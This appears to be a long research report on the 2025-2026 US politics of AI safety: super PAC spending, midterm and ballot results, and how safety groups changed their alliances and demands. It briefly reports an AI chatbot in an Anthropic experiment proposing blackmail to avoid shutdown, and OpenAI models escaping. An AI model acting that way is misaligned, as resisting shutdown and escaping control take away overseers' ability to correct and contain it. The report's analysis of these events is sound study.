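| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | No |

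White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. Its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

Public First's side won two of its three races in the table, but it spent slightly more on the loser than on the two winners combined. Including Bores, it spent between $14 million and $16 million on losers and less than $1 million on winners. Leading the Future lost both of its races in the table, but its $8.1 million against Bores would count as a success in any such tally. White's method of counting dollars corrects for safe seats, but it still counts a candidate's defeat as a victory for the fund even when the winner wants much the same laws.

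Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry's network did do badly, but Public First's own spending contributed little to that outcome. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported on 5 October that Sam Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Because he said this before the general election, he could only have been judging by the primaries and the public mood. OpenAI had also been trying for months to distance itself from Leading the Future, which gave Altman a reason to call the strategy a failure.

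### Whether the money changed results

Comparing winners' and losers' budgets cannot show how campaign spending affects election results. Donors favor likely winners, which makes their money look effective, but they also spend heavily to rescue struggling candidates, which makes it look ineffective. Political scientists therefore prefer experiments that randomly assign who sees a campaign's message.

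In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that neither affected which candidate people chose in a general election, because most voters already know which party they prefer. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't guide voters. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry let Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomise when and where his television ads ran. The ads moved opinion strongly, but most of the effect vanished within about a week, so timing also matters.

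The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries, where this evidence suggests it had the best chance of working. Bores's primary was a good example, since voters were choosing among Democrats and many knew little about him. The attacks may well have cost him votes that Public First's ads then won back. But if the effects of ads fade as quickly as they did for Perry's, the ICE ad that ran five months before the vote probably did little by itself. None of these ads were assigned at random, so the race cannot show how much either side's spending changed the vote.

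Ohio's Senate races in 2024 and 2026 allow a rough comparison for the general election. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, more than it had ever spent on one race, and he won. The voters, the opponent and the president's popularity had also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spending, but it suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money.

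That mood strongly favoured Democrats, who won control of Congress (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and took the governorship and a Senate seat in Texas. Most of the AI groups' candidates in the table above were Republicans, so many would probably have lost whatever their views on AI. Rich donors also failed in contests that had little to do with AI. Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

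Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that support for AI was itself a liability. The magazine had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and it classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87 percent) as AI "boosters". But it does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. The Senate evidence is weaker still, since only two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, which is 40 percent and not the 60 percent the article gives.

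### Whether it frightened legislators

Like Fairshake, the AI networks wanted to influence politicians whose races they never entered. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Before the primary, Molly White made a similar point to Michigan Public, noting that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

The main evidence that the spending deterred politicians comes from Bores himself. He wrote a week before the primary that Democratic leaders had "already told competitive candidates to steer clear of talking about AI". Gizmodo repeated this on the day of the vote but relied only on his word. Bores named no leaders or candidates, and he was asking readers to see his own race as a test of whether politicians could stand up to the industry. His claim may be true, but even then, party leaders might have given this advice because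 voters cared more about prices, not because they feared attack ads.

The spending did not appear to deter other politicians from supporting AI regulation. Lasher called for AI rules and a data centre moratorium in the same race that Leading the Future had chosen for its warning. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He then campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate contest on the same day that Bores lost. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that candidates in some general election races competed to appear more in favour of AI safety than their opponents.

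These examples come from people who spoke up. Deterrence would show mainly in what legislators did not do, such as bills they never introduced and amendments they did not oppose. A better test would compare how many legislators sponsored frontier AI bills before and after November 2025, in states where the industry had spent heavily and in states where it had not. That test would still need to separate the effect of election money from the effect of Trump's threats to sue states and withhold broadband funds.

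Spending on safe seats may also influence policy less visibly. Sledge suggested that the aim "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked congressional offices to meet with some of its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that those members were campaign donors. The experiment measured access rather than votes, and super PACs, unlike those donors, cannot give to campaigns directly. Still, an incumbent has good reason to talk to a group that has just spent several hundred thousand dollars on supportive ads.

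The threat also depends on the fund's reputation. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of Fairshake, and that its losses have greatly reduced this fear. Leading the Future never built such a reputation. It spent $8.1 million to help defeat one state legislator, and a main donor, Greg Brockman, then stopped giving.

### Whether it made AI an issue

Bot Mutiny quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the super PACs' money had raised AI's profile. This was certainly true in his district, where television viewers could hardly avoid the subject. Nationally, the super PACs probably did little to raise AI's profile directly, because most of their ads did not mention it. News coverage of the super PAC networks probably did more to make people aware of the dispute.

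Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

By November the most visible AI issue was data centres, which house the computers that train and run the models. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures but reports the same lopsided outcome.

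In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the votes to concern about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds pollution to these concerns and points out that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. The RAISE Act addresses different dangers, and residents could vote against a data centre without having a view on how companies should test frontier models.

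Data centres also featured in the main campaigns. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against them, nearly twice the total spending of all the AI super PACs. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline". In Newsweek's view, the AI industry's support for Graham made matters worse for her. This is possible, since the support fitted Andrews's portrait of a senator who put data centres ahead of household bills. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a temporary halt to building them.

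Safety advocates gained some potential allies among the politicians who have just campaigned against AI data centers, because those politicians have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. But they promised voters cheaper electricity and an end to tax breaks, and they can keep both promises without voting for any rules on frontier models.

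## How safety organisations changed their policy work and alliances

In the autumn of 2025, many leaders of safety groups were afraid to criticise OpenAI or the White House under their own names. But over the following year, safety groups made larger demands, paid for videos that reached millions of people, and found allies among unions, evangelicals and Trump supporters. Several of these changes began before the industry set up its election funds, so industry pressure only partly explains them.

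### Fear, lost time and lost access

Calvin published his account of OpenAI's subpoenas on 10 October 2025, and Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture four days later. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that many of the nonprofit leaders he contacted that week asked for anonymity to spare their groups from retaliation. He did not say how many. Although people who lobby in Washington often prefer to speak anonymously, these leaders gave a specific reason, and publicity is part of their job.

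Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, did speak openly. OpenAI had not subpoenaed his group. He told Zeff that the company wanted to silence its critics and discourage other nonprofits from joining them. He also noted that much of the safety movement was critical of Musk's own company, xAI, which would be odd if Musk were secretly directing the movement.

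It is harder to show that fear changed what these groups did. Encode's lawyer had to handle subpoenas during the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53, and insurers refused to cover the Midas Project. No group is known to have dropped a bill or withdrawn a report because of the attacks, though one that did would have had little reason to announce it. Three of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed (the Future of Life Institute, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public set of demands on AI companies. Overall funding for the field did not fall either, since Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its spending on technical safety and fieldbuilding in 2025.

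Safety groups lost most of their access to the White House when Trump took office, months before Sacks began attacking them. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks the money on both sides has made matters worse. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration does, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need their attention.

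The attacks had a more visible effect on what groups said about effective altruism. In March 2026 Sacks shared an essay that linked the Center for AI Safety to the movement. The next day the center wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, "the better", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The timing leaves little doubt that Sacks's post prompted the center's statement, though many people in the field had already dropped the effective altruist label after FTX collapsed.

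### Smaller demands, then larger ones

Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and then the much milder SB 53. This retreat began with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, not with the super PACs. In Washington, advocates spent much of the spring of 2025 trying to keep Congress from suspending state AI laws. MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against the moratorium. ARI also helped gather over 25,000 petitions and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. A small organisation that does all this has little time to draft a federal safety law.

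After the moratorium failed, safety organisations made larger demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. In May 2026 Humans First, a populist group that the Center for AI Safety had helped to create, published a letter from more than 60 Trump allies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the signatories asked the president to require approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Such a requirement would go far beyond SB 53 and come close to the licensing that Senator Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

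Some groups also adopted the industry's methods. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that the group Guardrails Action had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Leading the Future had made much the same threat to sponsors of safety bills a year earlier.

Groups with a bill before a legislature had to limit their demands to what could pass, a constraint that did not apply to groups that mainly addressed the public, of which there were more by 2026. The mild bills of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that the industry had frightened the whole movement into asking for less.

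### Children, jobs and paid videos

For years most safety advocates avoided the public and instead took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, where they tried to persuade their colleagues. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". Some feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* considers this fear reasonable in hindsight, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. The same article describes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 safety experts named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the movement's biggest mistakes. So some advocates had reasons to change course before the industry attacked them.

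The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships. Advocates increasingly talked about harms more familiar than extinction. After the midterms, Kleinman (2026), who heads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, accused AI companies in *Statement* of peddling "companions for children, replacement for workers" and of forcing data centres on unwilling communities. Kleinman did not mention extinction or loss of control.

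The institute had tested similar messages. In February 2026 it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Such questions show which of two statements people prefer, both chosen by the institute, but little about what voters would give up in exchange for safety rules.

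Advocates talked about security to reach Trump. The Humans First letter argued that "America First means American strength, American security" and complained that unelected elites were experimenting on the public.

Several groups also paid for videos. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme in 2025 that had funded 30 projects by the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

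This resembles the influencer campaign that Build American AI ran for the industry. But the institute advertises its programme and gives the planned budget on its application form, while the industry's campaign became public only through WIRED's reporting. Creators who take the safety groups' money also seem free to disagree with them. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

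But creators who need an audience have a reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. People who suspect safety advocates of fear-mongering can cite this story as evidence.

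These videos are the closest thing on record to the "propaganda money" that Sacks described, but they came too late to have caused Americans' distrust of AI. Concern jumped in Pew's surveys in 2023, two years before the institute's programme began.

### Republican populists and state officials

Opposition to the moratorium gave safety groups their first broad alliance in the weeks before the Senate vote of July 2025. Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors, along with Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. Greene had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

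These people agreed that Washington should not stop states from regulating AI, but many of them had little interest in frontier models. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter against the moratorium because it would have undone a new Texas law protecting children. She told Woolf that she still wanted Texas to be a "light touch" state. Sanders and the other governors endorsed Trump's goal of American AI dominance in their own letter. A politician with either goal could still oppose a law like SB 53.

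For the sake of the alliance, safety advocates said little about catastrophe. Brad Carson, ARI's president, argued in public that the moratorium would halt laws on children's safety, artists' rights and consumer protection. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, says that hardly anyone in the winning coalition had openly mentioned existential risk. It defends this as a way to defeat a bill, since opponents can raise any valid objection, but argues that passing a good bill requires people to say what it is really for. By that reasoning, the victory gave safety groups useful contacts but very little support for rules on frontier AI.

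The populists also had more influence at the decisive moment. Bannon and others angrily contacted Marsha Blackburn's office about her compromise with Ted Cruz, and she withdrew from it. Mike Davis, who runs the conservative Article III Project, claimed credit for his group and Bannon's show in a quotation reprinted by The Dallas Express.

The alliance held when Republican leaders tried again that winter. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes a think-tank executive who expected more such "horseshoe" coalitions between parts of the left and right. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy and called him "a representative of Big Tech". Criticism from a conservative was awkward for Sacks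 because he had portrayed opposition to the industry as a left-wing project.

Safety donors had less success when they tried to help Republicans win elections. The Democrats Public First backed won, except for Bores, who lost his primary, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage concludes that supporting Republicans who share the populists' suspicion of large technology companies did not work in 2026, a bad year for Republicans in general.

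### Child-safety groups

Blackburn's compromise, which exempted rules protecting children and artists, showed how easily lawmakers could separate child-safety groups from groups worried about frontier models. Cruz insisted that it "protected kids" and that outside interests had opposed it, while Blackburn said the wording did not satisfy "those who need these protections the most", according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). If Cruz had offered a stronger exemption, child-safety groups could have accepted it, and California could not have enforced SB 53. Trump's executive order that December similarly proposed national rules that would leave child safety to the states.

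Child-safety campaigners also faced setbacks. Blackburn's break with Cruz damaged relations in the Senate and complicated work on children's online safety bills that had previously had broad support, Axios reported in *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute has since done work that directly serves these groups. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions (chatbots that imitate friends or partners). This may help families, and it gives the institute a relationship with a prominent Republican. The work has little to do with superintelligence, though, and takes staff time that could go to frontier rules.

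### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, eight days after Sacks accused Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers with very different politics, including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

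OpenAI had subpoenaed the institute, so the statement is evidence that at least one target was not intimidated. The mid-October attacks probably did not prompt it, because recruiting so many well-known people takes longer than eight days.

Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, the 2025 statement proposed a policy, and a drastic one. But it did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how anyone would enforce a ban abroad. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The loose wording made it easier for both Bannon and Rice to sign, but it gives legislators little guidance for drafting a law.

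The institute also overstated its polling. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got that figure by subtracting from 100 the 5 percent who supported the existing, unregulated pace of development. When the same poll asked about superintelligence directly, 64 percent said nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, which is a much easier figure to defend.

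### Unions and churches

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, and none of them had known who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). Secrecy probably made it easier for political opponents to attend, but it also fit critics' description of the safety movement as a hidden network.

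The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March. i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists its five headings, which range from keeping humans in charge to holding companies responsible. In *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's preamble for the meeting, the organisers warned of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. The phrase links unemployment to loss of control, so both unions and safety groups can use it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, also co-founded a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations.

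Unions had opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, called it "a disaster for communities and working people". The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, endorsed the declaration. The teachers' federation has also given money to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, according to Gage.

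Gage reports that groups like Guardrails Alliance think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Safety advocates would fear an uncontrollable model even if workers or the public owned it. The two sides can ignore this difference while both are attacking the companies. The difference would matter if Congress considered public ownership of AI, or offered workers a share of the profits instead of safety tests.

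Churches came closer to sharing the safety movement's main fear. Steinhauser told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. CalMatters (2025) reported that the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the moratorium. But in May 2025 a group of ministers told the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to proceed responsibly and did not want to slow it, which conflicts with the aims of groups such as Pause AI. Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, signed the superintelligence statement while praising AI's potential to relieve suffering. The alliance seems to work as long as advocates oppose superintelligence and not AI in general.

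### Humans First

Joe Allen, a writer on Bannon's *War Room* show, considers it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one. Around May 2025 he began thinking about a movement of conservatives and disaffected liberals, and that summer he discussed it with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated an organisation for the movement in January 2026, and the Center lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

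Humans First launched in March with separate coalitions for the left and the right. Alexander McCoy, who had helped to organise events for Kamala Harris, led the left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right-wing one. According to Spitfire News, one of the group's early efforts was supporting a Florida AI bill backed by DeSantis.

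About 75 people attended a meeting in a Manhattan church hall that month, five months after Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan had urged safety groups to talk to "people in the real world". Half an hour after the meeting began, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that received more than 21 million views, and Musk called the essay he had shared "troubling".

In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier, Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists needed an organisation that conservatives would not recognise as theirs. He was largely right about the origins of Humans First. The center's staff helped conceive and finance it, and asked Steinhauser and others who should lead the conservative half. By August 2026 Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

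Schachtel had much less evidence that the supporters were fake or deceived. Allen had written about AI for years and denied that anyone had recruited or controlled him. Kremer told The New York Times that the lack of social media regulation had inspired her to get involved (*From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, 2026). Half of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, so the group had real people to organise. Schachtel also became an adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group that Sacks backs.

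A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First stopped trying to work across party lines and became a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, while the left-wing coalition began to form a separate one. Allen left because he disliked the split, and McCoy left too. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, argues that the attacks also played a significant part, because Trump listened to the critics and distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. If so, this is the clearest case of an organisation restructuring under pressure.

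The change did not end the attacks. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused Humans First of only posing as conservative. In August a source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

What happened to the group's biggest request supports part of that claim. When the Trump allies published their letter on 18 May 2026, officials were finishing a milder executive order, which would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for it. On 21 May, Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute campaign against it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back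 off AI executive order* (2026).

Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Trump later signed a weaker order, which Kremer claimed as a win. It also credits conservative pressure with changes to an earlier AI order in 2025. Populists can apparently cause Trump some trouble over AI, but the group's spokesman described its members as loyal to him, which limits what they can threaten.

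### Opponents of data centres

In July 2026 Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. Transformer attended a demonstration in New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and flooding rain. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise it, learned only that day about Kremer's role in the 6 January rally. The other protesters Transformer spoke to knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

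These residents wanted to stop a data centre from being built. Blocking one does not make any AI model safer, and the company may build it elsewhere, though the November ballot measures showed that anger at AI companies wins votes. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement will drop existential risk to please everyone else, and will waste its best asset, the credibility of its experts. McCoy replied that Congress will write AI laws for whichever organised groups turn up, so if the safety movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out".

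Both men may be right. The moratorium fight supports Leicht's prediction, since frontier risk almost disappeared from the debate. However, few people rank that risk highly, so advocates who refuse to join other causes may not get it addressed in any bill.

Mass politics has other risks for research organisations. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. A similar remark would have been far more damaging after the firebombing of Altman's house in April 2026.

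Humans First may also have made itself an easier target for the Republican committee chairmen who wanted investigations into who was funding opposition to data centres.

### Anthropic as an ally and a liability

Anthropic funded safety advocates through Public First. Its endorsement of SB 53 also let legislators answer the claim that no leading developer could accept such a law. As the White House's main target, Anthropic may also have drawn some attacks away from smaller groups. But its support made it easier to accuse safety advocates of working for Anthropic, a charge the industry's super PACs have made against "doomers" in general.

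Some safety advocates share part of this worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who exposed its exit agreements, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many were at risk of being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the safety evaluator METR, said in the 2024 survey that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

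Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action as a "dark money" vehicle and noted that it was then the only AI nonprofit of its kind passing money to super PACs. Transformer depends on the safety movement's largest donor, so this is some evidence that the donor's grantees can criticise their own side.

Other groups have opposed Anthropic directly. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside its San Francisco office at an event called Stop the AI Race, where Nate Soares spoke. They wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company agreed to one. Humans First was campaigning at the time for politicians to refuse money from all major AI companies. Anthropic had made its first $20 million gift to Public First Action a month earlier. When Anthropic warned in June about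 AI systems that improve themselves, the Future of Life Institute replied that the world was "approaching a runaway to superintelligence". In September the institute called for pressure on AI companies to limit work on such systems immediately.

By November the disagreement had become a debate about strategy. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one side as wanting to persuade developers to stop making their models more capable, and the other as wanting the most responsible developers to stay ahead. In practice the second approach means supporting Anthropic or a company like it. People who take that view have reason to be careful about rules that would slow Anthropic down, whose progress the other side considers part of the danger.

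Amodei's plan for a slowdown could bring some safety groups closer to the AI companies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that he proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. Evaluators could learn things that no outsider could before. But they would also depend on the company's goodwill, and those who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish a harsh report.

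### The new government and the incidents of 2026

Trump's victory would have pushed safety groups to the right even if nobody had attacked them. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, so anyone who wanted a federal law needed Republican help. The Washington Examiner reported that the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, had found half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms working for the AI safety movement and dismissed them as "cover", though groups in Washington ordinarily hire lobbyists who know the party in power.

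Events in 2026 then advanced the movement's demands more than its own campaigns had. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown after OpenAI's models escaped and, in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. By then OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements and supporting some state laws. According to Zeff, its policy staff had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

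The table sets each change against the pressures and the other likely causes.

| Change | When it appeared | Pressure by then | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in place of liability | Before August 2025 | Industry lobbying, no AI super PACs | Newsom's veto of SB 1047 |
| Alliance with Republican populists | May to July 2025 | Sacks's first posts, no AI super PACs | Republican government; the moratorium |
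| Paid work with creators | 2025 | Growing during the year | Low public interest in existential risk |
| A large election fund | November 2025 | Leading the Future active | Few; the fund was mainly a response |
| Center for AI Safety disowns effective altruism | March 2026 | Sacks's attack the day before | The movement's reputation after FTX |
| Humans First drops its left wing | April 2026 | The same attack, a month earlier | Differences between its two coalitions |
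| Laboratory leaders back a slowdown | September 2026 | White House opposed | Escaped models; a researcher's warning |

Only the election fund, the center's statement and the split in Humans First follow closely from the attacks. The alliances that most changed the movement's politics began with the moratorium. Large technology companies supported the moratorium, so it was also a form of industry pressure, but it threatened the laws advocates wanted rather than the advocates themselves.

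### Weakened, or pushed into wider politics

On one reading, the pressure weakened these groups by frightening their leaders, taking up their time and helping to break up a promising cross-party organisation. Those who kept campaigning learned to talk about children and electricity instead of the danger that had brought many of them into the field. Companies could tolerate a movement that wins arguments about chatbots and data centres but never gets a binding rule on frontier models.

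Zeff suggested the opposite in October 2025, writing that the industry's attacks might be a sign that the safety groups were succeeding. Events over the following year give this some support. Groups that had dealt mainly with researchers and officials gained unions and churches as allies, and some of their demands became stronger. After the midterms, Kleinman declared that "The pro-human movement is winning". Hiscott and Hendrycks thought it unclear how much AI had affected the results. They cited a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but noted that more people named corruption and the cost of living.

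Both readings can be true of different organisations. The Future of Life Institute had the money to answer a subpoena with a national campaign, while the Midas Project could not buy insurance. The public evidence is skewed towards the optimistic reading, because groups that grew bolder issued press releases and those that gave up a project had good reason to say nothing. The leaders who asked Zeff for anonymity probably know the most about this, but they have not said publicly what they did next.
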